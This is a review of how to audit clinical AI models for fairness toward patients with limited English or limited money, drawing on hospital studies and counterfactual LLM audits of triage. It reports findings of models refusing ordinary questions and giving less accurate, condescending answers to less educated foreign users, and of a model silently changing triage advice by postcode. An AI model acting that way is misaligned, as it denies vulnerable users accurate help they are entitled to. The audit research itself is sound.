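These figures cover only the incidents that staff reported, and Divi and colleagues could not establish how often incidents happened in either group. Under-reporting alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose both groups have 100 harmful incidents and 200 harmless ones. If staff report all of them for English speakers, a third of those reports involve harm. If staff miss half of the harmless ones among patients with limited English, who can't easily complain, the share in that group rises to half, although both groups were equally safe. One hospital also supplied 157 of the 251 limited-English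 reports.

A later study of hospitalised children reduces this worry, because the researchers actively looked for adverse events and included reports from families. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, children whose parents were not comfortable with English had significantly higher odds of an adverse event, including preventable ones. The evidence on deaths is less consistent. *Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events* cites several studies in which language appeared to make no difference to deaths in hospital. *Long Overdue*, a study of interpreter phones on hospital wards, cites evidence of higher mortality from sepsis when hospitals did not use professional interpreters.

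The best-supported argument for professional interpreters is that they reduce errors. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* summarises a 2003 analysis of 13 recorded paediatric visits by Spanish-speaking families, in which 63% of interpreting errors could have had clinical consequences. Untrained interpreters were more likely than hospital interpreters to make such errors. One interpreter left out questions about drug allergies, and another told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into her child's ears. *Bridging the Language Gap in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that professional interpreters reduce clinically significant errors by roughly 53% to 75%, based mostly on hospital studies in paediatrics and general medicine.

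The effect on length of stay is harder to establish. In an Australian study reported in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, patients who had an interpreter only in the emergency department had much shorter stays (a rate ratio of 0.41), while those who had one only on the ward had much longer stays (2.22). Ward interpreters are unlikely to double the time people spend in hospital, since a patient who stays two weeks has more chances to meet one than a patient who leaves the next morning. The shorter stays with emergency interpreters could also be misleading if hospitals find interpreters more easily for simpler cases. Several studies also associate interpreters with fewer readmissions, although according to *Bridging the Language Gap in Healthcare*, this depends on the hospital and how well it integrates the service.

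So the extra risk seems to come largely from failed communication rather than differences in disease. If so, an auditor should expect a model to change its response mostly in ways that restore communication.

### The legal duty in the United States

One of those changes is compulsory for American hospitals that receive federal money. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes, and a federal regulation applies it to language. The regulation, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires providers to take reasonable steps to give each such patient meaningful access to care. The version in force on 20 July 2026 includes these rules:

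- Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and where a patient needs interpreting the provider must offer a qualified interpreter.
- The provider may not ask patients to bring or pay for their own interpreter.
- A child may interpret only as a stopgap in an emergency, when there is an imminent threat and no qualified interpreter is immediately available.
- An accompanying adult may interpret if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present, and it is appropriate.
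- A qualified human translator must review machine translation when the text is critical or accuracy is essential.
- The patient may decline the help.

Recent federal actions have caused confusion about this duty. Executive Order 14224 of 2025 made English the official language and, as the interpreting company Linguava notes, revoked earlier instructions that required agencies to maintain language plans. But an executive order cannot change the Section 1557 regulations, according to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that a court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions but that its core protections remained in effect.

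In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, a separate law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The department still enforces the ban on intentional discrimination. Patients may now find it harder to challenge a neutral-looking policy on the grounds that it harms people with limited English. The duty to offer an interpreter remains because it is in the Section 1557 regulations and doesn't depend on proving a disparate impact.

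An auditor can therefore treat the offer of an interpreter as an expected change, and has a firmer basis for doing so than clinical opinion. A model fails if it suggests letting the patient's ten-year-old translate in a routine visit, or if it translates the discharge instructions itself and tells the nurse to hand them over unchecked. The requirement is only to offer an interpreter, so a model shouldn't insist on one after the patient has refused.

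### What should change and what should not

The other outputs depend on whether the clinician has obtained a full history. The auditor should state this in the vignette, because it can't be inferred from "needs an interpreter" alone.

| Output | Interpreter present, history complete | No interpreter yet, history incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Same | Provisional, with a list of what to ask |
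| Urgency | Same | Same, or higher if the missing facts could hide a danger |
| Tests | Same | An interpreter first if the patient is stable, otherwise tests now |
| Pain relief | Same | Same for the same apparent pain, with a check for allergies |
| Other treatment | Same | Same if it can't wait, otherwise after the history |
| Disposition | Same | No discharge until she understands the plan |
| Follow-up | With an interpreter, and perhaps sooner | With an interpreter, and perhaps sooner |
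| Wording | Same facts, in her language | Same facts, in her language |

Pain relief needs its own row because staff find out about pain mostly by asking. Divi and colleagues mention pain medication and allergies as needs that clinicians may struggle to assess across a language barrier. If both versions of a vignette give a pain score of eight out of ten, there is no reason for the model's output to treat the patients differently. If the score is missing, the output should request one, obtained through an interpreter or with a translated pain scale, and must not treat a patient's quietness as a sign of comfort.

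The argument for earlier follow-up is that misunderstandings do less damage if caught soon. *Assessing the Gaps in Medical Student Usages of Professional Interpreter Services* cites a study of children's emergency visits in which 58% of English-speaking parents saw a doctor afterwards, compared with 40% of those with limited English. An earlier appointment does little for parents who don't attend, so a good plan would also have someone book it and confirm it in the family's language.

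The same paper cites a finding that among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, those with limited English were less likely to be taking warfarin. This blood thinner requires regular blood tests and careful dosing. A doctor might withhold it from a patient who can't follow the instructions, but a patient with limited English can follow them with an interpreter's help. An auditor should require the model to make the same recommendation about blood thinners whether or not the patient speaks English well, but expect the monitoring arrangements to differ.

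### More tests, or an interpreter

How much testing a model should recommend is the hardest output to specify. *Assessing the Gaps in Medical Student Usages of Professional Interpreter Services* cites an emergency department study in which patients with limited English and abdominal pain had three times as many abdominal CT scans as other patients. Each scan exposes the patient to radiation, but a doctor who can't find out when the pain began or whether it moved is right to be less certain.

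An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that a doctor orders a scan whenever the probability of appendicitis lies between 5% and 60%, the two thresholds of the testing model. After an examination without a history, a group of 100 patients each have a probability of 10%. If the doctor could question them, 80 would give reassuring answers that lower the probability to 2.5%, and 20 would give worrying answers that raise it to 40%. The average is unchanged:

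0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%

The doctor scans 20 of the 100 patients if an interpreter is present and all 100 if not. Each scan is correct given what the doctor knows, and the doctor applies the same thresholds to everyone, but without an interpreter, 80 of the scans are done in place of a conversation.

Real data suggest that some of this substitution happens. *It's the difference between life and death*, a study of interpreters' views, reports that patients with limited English undergo more unnecessary investigations, and *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* links professional interpreters to fewer unnecessary tests. These are associations, and someone who calls a scan unnecessary usually knows the result, which the doctor did not know when ordering it.

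Whether a model should order the scan depends on how stable the patient is and how soon an interpreter is available. If she is stable and an interpreter can be on the phone in five minutes, the model should recommend the call first. If her blood pressure is falling, waiting is dangerous and ordering the scan right away is cautious care. The answer format therefore needs an option to get an interpreter and then decide.

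The auditor can also separate the effect of the label from that of the missing history. One pair of vignettes gives the full history for an English speaker and for a patient with an interpreter, and the model must recommend the same tests for both. A second pair omits the same facts for a patient with limited English who has no interpreter and for an English speaker who can't follow the questions because he has lost his hearing aids and glasses. The recommended tests should match here too. If the model recommends a scan only for the patient with limited English, poor information can't explain the difference.

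### A registry of defensible directions

FairMedAgent, software by Bellibatlu and colleagues for auditing clinical AI agents, includes a registry for recording such judgements. Each entry pairs an attribute with a task, such as limited English with follow-up, and gives the direction of difference that is clinically defensible. They fixed the registry on 27 June 2026, before any runs that would use it. When a difference runs in the registered direction, the software reports it descriptively and does not count it as confirmation of bias, but a difference in the opposite direction can still count.

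The registry lists a shorter interval before follow-up and more referrals as defensible differences for patients with limited English. If a model recommends that English speakers return in two weeks and patients with limited English return in one, the audit describes the difference. If it recommends that patients with limited English return in six weeks, the audit can test the difference as possible bias.

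Bellibatlu and colleagues rejected exemptions in both directions because these would excuse the disparities the audit is meant to detect. An auditor who exempted the whole pair because language is relevant to follow-up would have excused the six-week interval along with the one-week interval. The researchers leave age out of the registry for a related reason. Emergency staff sometimes rank elderly patients as less urgent than they are, and hospitals sometimes treat people too aggressively at the end of life, so exempting either direction would hide a known harm. The researchers never exempt stigmatising language in the notes, whatever the attribute.

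The registry has no exemption for extra tests, such as CT scans, in patients with limited English, so an audit can still count such a difference as bias. That is reasonable when the vignette gives a full history but too strict when it doesn't.

The registry also specifies the direction of a permitted difference but not its size, so a model that referred every patient with limited English to a specialist would comply. Because the registry permits differences without requiring them, a model that ignored language and never booked an interpreter would also comply. The auditor has to add expected changes separately.

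The entries are also the researchers' own assertions, and no clinician has adjudicated them. FairMedAgent's separate lists of acceptable actions have had little clinical review. One geriatrician reviewed four drafts in August 2026, two of them outside her specialty. The registry has not yet affected any published finding. In a pilot with four vignettes, a change to limited English altered 4 of 24 actions, while rerunning an identical description altered 5. The registry is mainly useful for now as a dated commitment that others can challenge before the results arrive.

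### Answer quality for people with weaker English

Everything so far concerns the plan a model recommends, but a model may also give less accurate information to people whose English is weak. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all released by early 2024 and since superseded. They placed a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question and varied the person's level of English, education and country. The questions came from TruthfulQA (817 questions about common misconceptions) and SciQ (1,000 science exam questions). The questions stayed in standard English, so the study mostly tested how the models responded to the description of the person, not whether the models could read non-native writing.

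On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for non-native speakers than when there was no biography. On SciQ, the evidence was weaker, and only Llama and Claude showed a drop. The largest falls came when weak English and little education coincided. One experiment used closely matched biographies, with these percentages of correct answers on SciQ:

| Model | No biography | US, more education | US, less education | Iran, more education | Iran, less education |
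|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's fall to 69.3% is large and hard to justify. But Llama lost 21 points even for the well-educated American, and scored higher for the less educated one. Adding any biography caused most of Llama's drop, so comparing its scores to those with no biography overstates the effect of who the person is. GPT-4 barely changed. The table also shows that being foreign had little effect on its own, since Claude answered almost as well for the educated Iranian as with no biography.

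Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, including imitations of broken English. For some users from Iran or Russia, Claude declined questions about anatomy, women's health and drugs that it answered for other users. The stated reason in some refusals was to avoid misleading someone with the user's background. The correct answer to a science question does not depend on who asks, so an auditor can require the same choice for everyone.

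The explanation that accompanies the answer may need shorter sentences and common words to be of equal quality for patients with limited English. *It’s the difference between life and death* reports that these patients understand discharge instructions less well, so giving everyone identical text does not give everyone equal information. But simplifying can make a reply worse if the model leaves things out. *MIRA* similarly calls for tests of whether attempts to improve answers keep them complete and usable.

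An auditor can list the facts that must be the same in every version of the reply, and allow vocabulary and sentence length to differ. For the woman with cellulitis, these facts would include the name of the antibiotic, the dose, the number of days, the signs that mean she should return and where to go. The auditor can then show the versions to readers with limited English and ask what they would do if the redness spread overnight. A simpler reply passes if more of them answer correctly than with the standard reply, but fails if the model simplified it by leaving out the warning.

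## Money and life circumstances in care plans

Most audits of medical models look for answers that change when they should stay the same. Saul Weiner, Alan Schwartz and colleagues looked for the opposite mistake in doctors. In a 2010 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, they sent actors posing as patients to clinics. Some of these patients had circumstances that would make the textbook plan fail, and the researchers counted how often the doctors discovered those circumstances and adapted the plan.

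### Actors with a hidden problem

The actors made about 400 visits to 111 internists (specialists in adult medicine) at 14 practices. The doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. According to Medical Xpress' *Physicians perform poorly when patients need special care* (2010), each script contained two clues, one medical and one about the patient's life. In one case, a 42-year-old man with worsening asthma mentions that he coughs at night and has lost his job. The cough may be a sign of acid reflux, and he may not be able to afford his inhaler without a job. The actor always gives both clues, but his answers to follow-up questions depend on which of four versions of the case the researchers chose for that visit.

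| Version | What the doctor learns by asking | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomplicated | Neither problem is present | 73% |
| Medical complication | He has reflux | 38% |
| Life circumstance | He can't afford the inhaler | 22% |
| Both | He has reflux and can't afford the inhaler | 9% |

The percentages cover all four cases in the study. The 38% figure comes from the journal; Medical Xpress reports 28%. Health Data Management's *Are Contextual Errors Really A Mystery?* describes another case, a woman who needs a check-up before a hip replacement. She mentions that she is the only carer for her adult son, who has muscular dystrophy. If the doctor checks only whether she is fit for surgery, nobody will have arranged care for her son while she recovers.

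This design penalises guessing as well as inattention. A doctor who ignores the lost job will miss the problem in two of the four versions, while one who gives every unemployed patient a cheaper drug will do so needlessly for half of them. The doctors followed up 51% of the clues about circumstances and 63% of the medical ones. Asking was usually necessary for a correct plan but didn't guarantee one. Doctors who dealt well with the patient's circumstances spent no more time with patients, on average, than those who missed them.

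The study used only four cases, and the researchers built an opportunity for error into every visit, so the 22% does not estimate how often doctors get this right in ordinary practice.

These errors are also hard to find afterwards. Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues estimated in *Uncharted territory* that mistakes of all kinds in 399 of the visits would have cost about $174,000 in missed and unnecessary care. Someone reviewing only the medical records would have found $8,745 of this, or about 5%. When a doctor raises the dose of a drug that the patient can't afford, the note looks sensible because cost never came up. Schwartz and Weiner own a company that offers assessments using actors, so they have an interest in showing that records miss a lot. Still, an auditor who takes the correct answers from past records is likely to copy the doctors' omissions.

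### From clue to plan

The same team later divided the process into four steps. The doctor notices a clue, asks about it, learns of a relevant circumstance and changes the plan to deal with it. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient who injects insulin and has lost control of his diabetes. The doctor asks why and learns that the patient's eyesight is failing. Prefilled syringes may then help more than a higher dose.

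Doctors often confuse patients' circumstances with their preferences. For *On paper it was a surgical success*, Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues (2026) asked 18 Dutch hospital specialists for cases where a patient's context had mattered. In 11 of the 45 cases, the doctors described a preference instead, such as a woman's refusal to be resuscitated. The difference matters when money is involved, because a man who can't pay for the better inhaler doesn't necessarily prefer the cheaper one.

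Whether a circumstance is relevant also depends on the decision. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* (Weir, Staggers and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a patient who cannot drive. This may not affect the choice of blood pressure drug, but it may affect the decision to prescribe warfarin, because the patient has to travel for frequent blood tests.

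Clues are often false alarms. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013) had patients carry hidden recorders into appointments with 139 trainee doctors at two US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The researchers found 548 clues, such as missed appointments and unfilled prescriptions, and confirmed a relevant circumstance behind 208 of them. But the doctors had asked about only 177 of the clues, so some of the unconfirmed clues may also have reflected real problems.

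*Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) gives a better estimate, from a larger VA programme. Clinicians asked about 3,768 clues and found a relevant circumstance behind 57% of them, so assuming a problem in every case would have been wrong about 43% of the time.

### Feedback and prompts

Patients seem to do better when doctors address their circumstances. In the 2013 study, the original problem improved in 71% of cases where the plan addressed the circumstance (68 of 96) and in 46% of cases where it did not (28 of 61). In the later VA programme, the figures were 73% and 46%. Both comparisons are observational, and doctors may find it easier to address problems that would have improved anyway.

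The VA programme tried to get clinicians to address patients' circumstances more often. Between 2017 and 2019, patients at six sites recorded 4,496 visits with 666 clinicians. Trained coders listened to the recordings, and the clinicians discussed anonymous examples at monthly meetings. Four sites were new to the programme and began with recordings only, then added feedback in a random order. The share of circumstances that clinicians addressed rose from 67% before feedback to 72% afterwards.

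Weiner and colleagues also found that the hospitalisation rate fell from 19.0% to 16.5%, while visits to emergency departments did not change. They estimate that the programme avoided 987 hospital stays and saved $25.2 million, at a cost of about $337,000. The fall in hospital stays is surprisingly large for a five-point improvement in attention. The hospitalisation analysis adjusted for the site and the patients' characteristics, but they don't mention adjusting for calendar time. Feedback at the new sites came after the baseline period, so a general decline in hospital stays could account for some of the savings.

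The 2022 study was a randomised trial of prompts in electronic health records. Before 452 primary care visits in Chicago, patients answered questions about difficulties with their care, and software searched their records for clues such as missed appointments and paying for care themselves. The clinician saw this information in the visit note, sometimes with an alert, for 177 visits chosen at random but not for the other 275.

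| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician asked about the clue | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Plan addressed the circumstance | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| Problem had improved at follow-up | 48.5% | 42.6% |

The first two differences were statistically significant after adjustment, but the difference in outcomes was not. The analysis of outcomes is hard to interpret because it held constant whether the plan addressed the circumstance. A prompt would be expected to help by improving the plan, so the analysis excluded the most likely benefit. The raw figures show no benefit either, but the trial was probably too small to detect one. If addressing a circumstance raises the chance of improvement by 27 percentage points, as in the VA programme, then addressing about eight more in every 100 would produce only about two extra improvements.

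Reminders can make clinicians ask more often, but the evidence that this improves patients' health is still weak. *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs*, a small study of trainee paediatricians, suggests that clinicians still often fail to ask. The trainees asked about 6 of 50 clues, and feedback made no significant difference.

### The same error in AI systems

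*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "contextual error" for medical AI too. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) found many such errors. In that study, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed the medicines of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician checked the results. The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, but its answer was fully correct for only 46.9% of the 277.

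The researchers identified 178 failures. Only 25 were factual, such as a wrong belief about what a drug contains. The other 153 were contextual:

- In 51, the model was too confident when it should have sought more information.
- In 49, it applied a standard guideline without adjusting for the patient.
- In 30, it misunderstood how British health care works in practice.
- In 23, it had the right goal but suggested an unsafe way of reaching it.

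One patient was a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease who had stopped taking four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, which the clinician considered inappropriate at that stage of her life. Another patient took two strengths of the same blood pressure drug to make up a 3.75 mg dose, which no single tablet provides. The model treated the smaller tablet as a mistake and recommended stopping it.

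These failures mostly concern frailty, uncertainty and local practice, not poverty. The records contained only coded entries, without the free-text notes where a doctor might mention that a patient was skipping tablets to save money. The study therefore shows that a model can give patients standard advice that doesn't suit them, but not how often it overlooks a patient's lack of money.

Normand and colleagues also ran a counterfactual audit by adding a line about ethnicity to each record. The average score was 0.472 for White, 0.474 for Asian and 0.471 for Black patients. An auditor who relied on this comparison would have missed that the system gave more than half of the patients an answer that was at least partly wrong.

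Google researchers found failures that did involve money. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash 2,257 health questions, each matched with a real patient's anonymised record. Access to the record made the answers more helpful, but they sometimes failed to account for financial difficulties, food insecurity or homelessness mentioned in it. One patient had found physical therapy useful but switched to exercises at home because the therapy "got expensive". The model recommended physical therapy as a main next step without mentioning the cost.

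Sayres and colleagues describe such omissions as uncommon and identified them mostly through another AI model's ratings. Under their rating scheme, an answer should take account of the cost of care and access to it when these are relevant, and should avoid stereotypes and forced references to personal details. An auditor needs both criteria because a model can fail a poor patient by ignoring a documented problem or by inventing one.

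### Acting on a guess

*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tests how models respond to signs of wealth or poverty. In the test case, a patient describes two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of raised pressure in the skull. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the patient to the emergency room in 73% of runs when she said she lived in public housing, and in 23% when she said she lived in one of the city's nicer postcodes. Its average severity rating was close to 8 out of 10 in both cases.

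Wong then gave the models only a US postcode. Gemini recommended the emergency room in 75.1% of runs for low-income areas and 63.7% for high-income ones, and the low-income rate was higher in all six pairs of postcodes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect. None of Gemini's 2,100 replies to the postcode versions mentioned income, cost or location.

Wong accepts that poverty could justify a different disposition, since patients without insurance or a regular doctor may have nowhere else to go. But a postcode describes a neighbourhood, not the patient's own access to care. And whatever the condition, the patient can't correct an assumption the model doesn't mention. Wong's most decisive objection, which is specific to the headache case, is that these symptoms need urgent assessment in anyone, so the model was sending too few wealthy patients to hospital.

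Omar and colleagues found that other models recommended advanced imaging less often for poorer people. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that three Chinese models, now outdated, more often recommended sending uninsured and low-income patients to another hospital. They interpret this as a possible refusal to treat, although some referrals could have been to hospitals with better facilities.

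*Where Should I Study? (2025)* reports a similar pattern outside medicine. The reputation score of the universities a Mistral model recommended was 41% lower for users described as low economic class than for users described as high economic class. Many universities offer scholarships, so the model left out places that some of the low economic class users could have attended.

### Adapting to an unfair constraint

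Recommending a cheaper drug can be the best advice for a patient who can't pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most effective inhaler controls asthma in 80 of every 100 people who use it, and a cheaper one in 60. Suppose also that 90% of patients use an inhaler they can afford, but only 30% use one they can't. The most effective inhaler works for 72 of every 100 patients who can afford it (0.9 × 80) but only 24 of every 100 who can't (0.3 × 80). Everyone can afford the cheaper one, which works for 54 of every 100 (0.9 × 60). If no help with the cost is available, a patient who can't pay is more than twice as likely to benefit from being prescribed the cheaper inhaler as the most effective one.

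Suppose 100 patients mention that they have lost their jobs. If the VA programme's figure holds for them, 57 can't afford the best inhaler and 43 can.

| What the model does | Patients with controlled asthma |
|---|---|
| Recommends the best inhaler to everyone | 45 |
| Recommends the cheaper inhaler to everyone | 54 |
| Asks, then recommends what each patient can afford | 62 |
| Asks, and finds help with the cost for half of those who can't pay | 67 |

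On these numbers, a model that assumes poverty without asking does better on average than one that ignores the lost job. But it lowers the chance of asthma control from 72% to 54% for the 43 patients who could have paid. Asking avoids that loss. Patients who can't pay still have a worse chance than the others, because of the drug's price rather than anything about their asthma.

A doctor who prescribes the cheaper inhaler can tell the patient that it is second best and argue with the insurer. A model that makes the same substitution in millions of conversations, without explanation, recommends the worse drug to patients who have less access to the better one, as if it were the right treatment for them. Patients who never hear about the better drug can't apply for help or borrow money to buy it. If they receive what the model recommended, their records may not show that they went without it.

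But giving every patient the same advice doesn't make access any fairer. Although it keeps the model from taking part in an unequal system, it can leave some patients with prescriptions they can't fill, as happened to the homeless man in the UCLA case.

The dilemma arises only when the cheaper option is worse. If a generic drug works as well as the expensive brand, the model should recommend it to rich patients too, and an auditor can require the same recommendation for everyone.

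### Telling, asking and helping

The model could name both the best treatment and the affordable one, and explain the difference. The patient then knows what he is giving up and can decide whether to look for the money. But hearing about a treatment he can't afford may only distress him. An auditor who adopts this approach should require the model to name the same best treatment in both versions of a case, and allow an extra option for the patient with less money. If the reply to the poorer patient leaves out the best treatment, the model fails, even if the cheaper treatment is reasonable.

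Alternatively, the model could adapt its advice only after the patient confirms the problem. The VA figures support this, because so many clues turn out to be false alarms. However, some patients are ashamed to admit that they can't pay, and some systems give only one reply, so they can't ask first. To test this approach, an auditor can use the actors' method and prepare fixed answers to the question about cost. The model should ask when the clue appears, keep the original plan if the patient can pay, and reconsider it if he can't.

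The model could also offer help before it withdraws treatment. Weiner and colleagues describe a diabetic patient whose medicines were stolen twice from the entrance to his building. The clinician kept the treatment the same but had the medicines sent to the hospital pharmacy for collection, and the patient's blood sugar improved. Similarly, the woman who needs a new hip may need a temporary carer for her son rather than a cancelled operation. Weiner and colleagues cite a National Academy of Medicine report that lists adjustment (changing the care to fit the patient's situation) and assistance (helping with the situation itself) as separate activities. An audit that scores only the choice of drug can detect adjustment but will miss assistance.

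Under this approach, the poorer patient's plan should contain every useful treatment in the richer patient's plan, plus any help needed to obtain it. An auditor can count removals and additions separately. More care isn't always better, since an unnecessary emergency visit can leave an uninsured patient with a large bill. As with supervised beds, the vignette should state what help is available locally.

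These approaches work best together. For the man with asthma, an auditor could write the requirements like this, taking a patient who still has his job as the comparison:

| What the model has learned | Best drug named | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| He lost his job | Same | Ask about cost before changing the drug |
| He lost his job but can afford the inhaler | Same | Same |
| He can't afford it, and help is available | Same | Same drug, with help to pay for it |
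| He can't afford it, and no help is available | Same | Cheaper drug, with the difference explained |

The cheaper drug is an expected change only in the last row. The FairMedAgent registry has no exemption for insurance status, so an auditor using it would have to add one for that row.

If a model can give only one reply, it could tell every patient which treatment is best and what to ask for if the cost is a problem. This advice would also reach employed patients who struggle to pay for medicines, and the model would not have to guess who is poor. The auditor could then require the same sentence about cost in every version where the patient's finances are unknown, whatever the patient's job or postcode.

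## Emergency triage and the exclusion of social context

A patient's money, language and housing can change which care plan is right for her, but they should have much less effect on how soon she is seen. Emergency nurses decide how urgently a patient needs attention within minutes of her arrival, in a step called triage. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which UCSF's *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (2024) describes as a 1-to-5 scale for directing care to the patients with the highest need.

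| Level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate life-saving intervention |
| 2 | High risk, confused or hard to rouse, or in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Stable, and likely to need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan |
| 4 | Stable, and likely to need one resource |
| 5 | Stable, and likely to need none |

Triage levels depend on the patient's condition and on what the department will have to do for her. The decision covers the next few hours. If she can't afford her inhaler, that matters from the next day, and staff can deal with it later in the visit. Triage also ranks patients against each other, so moving one up the queue makes another wait longer, whereas booking an interpreter for one patient has little effect on the next.

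Human triage is also inaccurate, and its errors differ between groups. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff put about a third of the most urgent cases at the wrong level. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be undertriaged, meaning ranked as less urgent than their condition warranted. A rule that lets social details affect urgency could make it seem acceptable for models to repeat this disparity.

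In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) assume that sex and race should never change the triage level, because the ESI guidelines contain no demographic rules. They admit that sex may sometimes justify a different level. The lack of demographic rules is weak support for their assumption, since guideline writers may leave out a rule because nurses already apply it.

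The exclusion is also incomplete at levels 3 to 5, which depend on the resources a patient is expected to need. If a homeless patient with mild stomach pain needs an early scan because she may be unable to return, the scan could move her from level 4 to level 3, ahead of a housed patient who is just as sick. An auditor can avoid this by stating the expected tests in the vignette, or by asking the model about danger and resources separately.

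### One phrase at a time

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, published by Manar Aljohani and colleagues in October 2026, tests this exclusion on children. They chose 352 well-documented cases from a dataset of about 117,600 emergency visits and gave them to ten open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Each model ranked the urgency of a case first without any added phrase, then with one of 39 phrases added. The phrases covered 18 characteristics, from race and insurance to how crowded the department was. The researchers dropped one model because its answers varied too much between identical runs.

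For each case and phrase, they calculated

Δ = level with the phrase − level without it

Level 1 is the most urgent, so a positive Δ means that the phrase made the patient less urgent. They counted three things:

- undertriage shifts, where Δ > 0
- overtriage shifts, where Δ < 0
- significant shifts, where the level moved by more than one in either direction

Separate counts matter because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rated patients as more urgent in 20.41% of comparisons and less urgent in 20.34%, so its average shift was almost zero even though about 41% of its answers had changed.

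The names of these measures can mislead because the measures compare a model's answer with its own first answer, not with the correct level. If a model wrongly puts a mild case at level 2 and a phrase moves it to level 3, the audit records an undertriage shift, even though the second answer may be right.

The most stable model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Aljohani and colleagues had trained further on triage cases with nurse-assigned levels. It changed its answer in 5.27% of comparisons, down from 16.02% before that training. (Plain averages of the phrase-by-phrase results are about 6% and 20%.) Neither greater size nor medical training guaranteed stability. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 40.75% of comparisons, and MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model from Google, did so in 41.18%.

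These percentages measure counterfactual sensitivity, which is Aljohani and colleagues' term for any shift in a model's answers. They reserve "potential bias" for shifts caused by a non-clinical or clinically unjustified detail. The overall figures include shifts caused by phrases such as "ambulance with EMS pre-notification", which means the crew called ahead and may be good evidence that a child is seriously ill. For demographic phrases alone, the trained model changed 4.6% of its answers and the original model changed 19.2%. For phrases about money and living conditions, the figures were 5.1% and 16.8%.

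The trained model's advantage also appeared in a second set of 245 teaching cases modelled on the ESI handbook, but its training data included 245 handbook-style cases. If these are the same cases, the second test partly measures memorization. Nurses supplied the training labels, so the model may also have learned any mistakes they tend to make, as Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge.

### Positive controls

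Aljohani and colleagues checked whether the answers were stable because the added text was being ignored. They added findings that should make a child's case more urgent and counted how often the triage level changed.

| Added finding | Original model: more urgent | Trained model: more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure on arrival | 85.8% | 100% |
| Blue skin, needs help breathing at once | 94.6% | 100% |
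| Severe breathing trouble, low oxygen | 85.8% | 92.6% |
| New confusion | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| Severe pain, 10 out of 10 | 63.9% | 89.8% |
| Likely to need tests, fluids and medication | 35.8% | 39.5% |

The trained model responded to clinical facts more strongly than the original did, so its stability did not come from ignoring the details of the case. The low figure in the last row is not a failure in itself, because needing several resources should move a child from level 4 or 5 to level 3 but should not move a child already at level 3 or a more urgent level. The trained model's answer changed in 44.6% of these cases, but in 5.1% it rated the child less urgent, which is hard to defend.

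These controls are a good minimum, but a seizure is so obvious that a model could pass that control and still overlook a subtler danger sign. All the controls also add findings that should raise urgency, so a model that became more cautious whenever anyone added a clinical sentence would do well on them. An auditor could add a reassuring finding, such as a child who was drowsy but is now playing and drinking, and check that urgency falls. Aljohani and colleagues report controls only for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. MedLLaMA2-7B kept its answer in 89% of demographic comparisons, but without controls nobody can tell whether it was fair or ignored the additions.

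A tool can also triage poorly even if its recommendations stay stable when a patient's social details change. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases under 16 conditions. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect on its recommendations, though the study could not rule out differences large enough to matter. But the tool undertriaged 52% of the emergencies, sending some patients with failing breathing or a dangerous complication of diabetes to a check-up in one or two days.

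### Details the prompt ruled out

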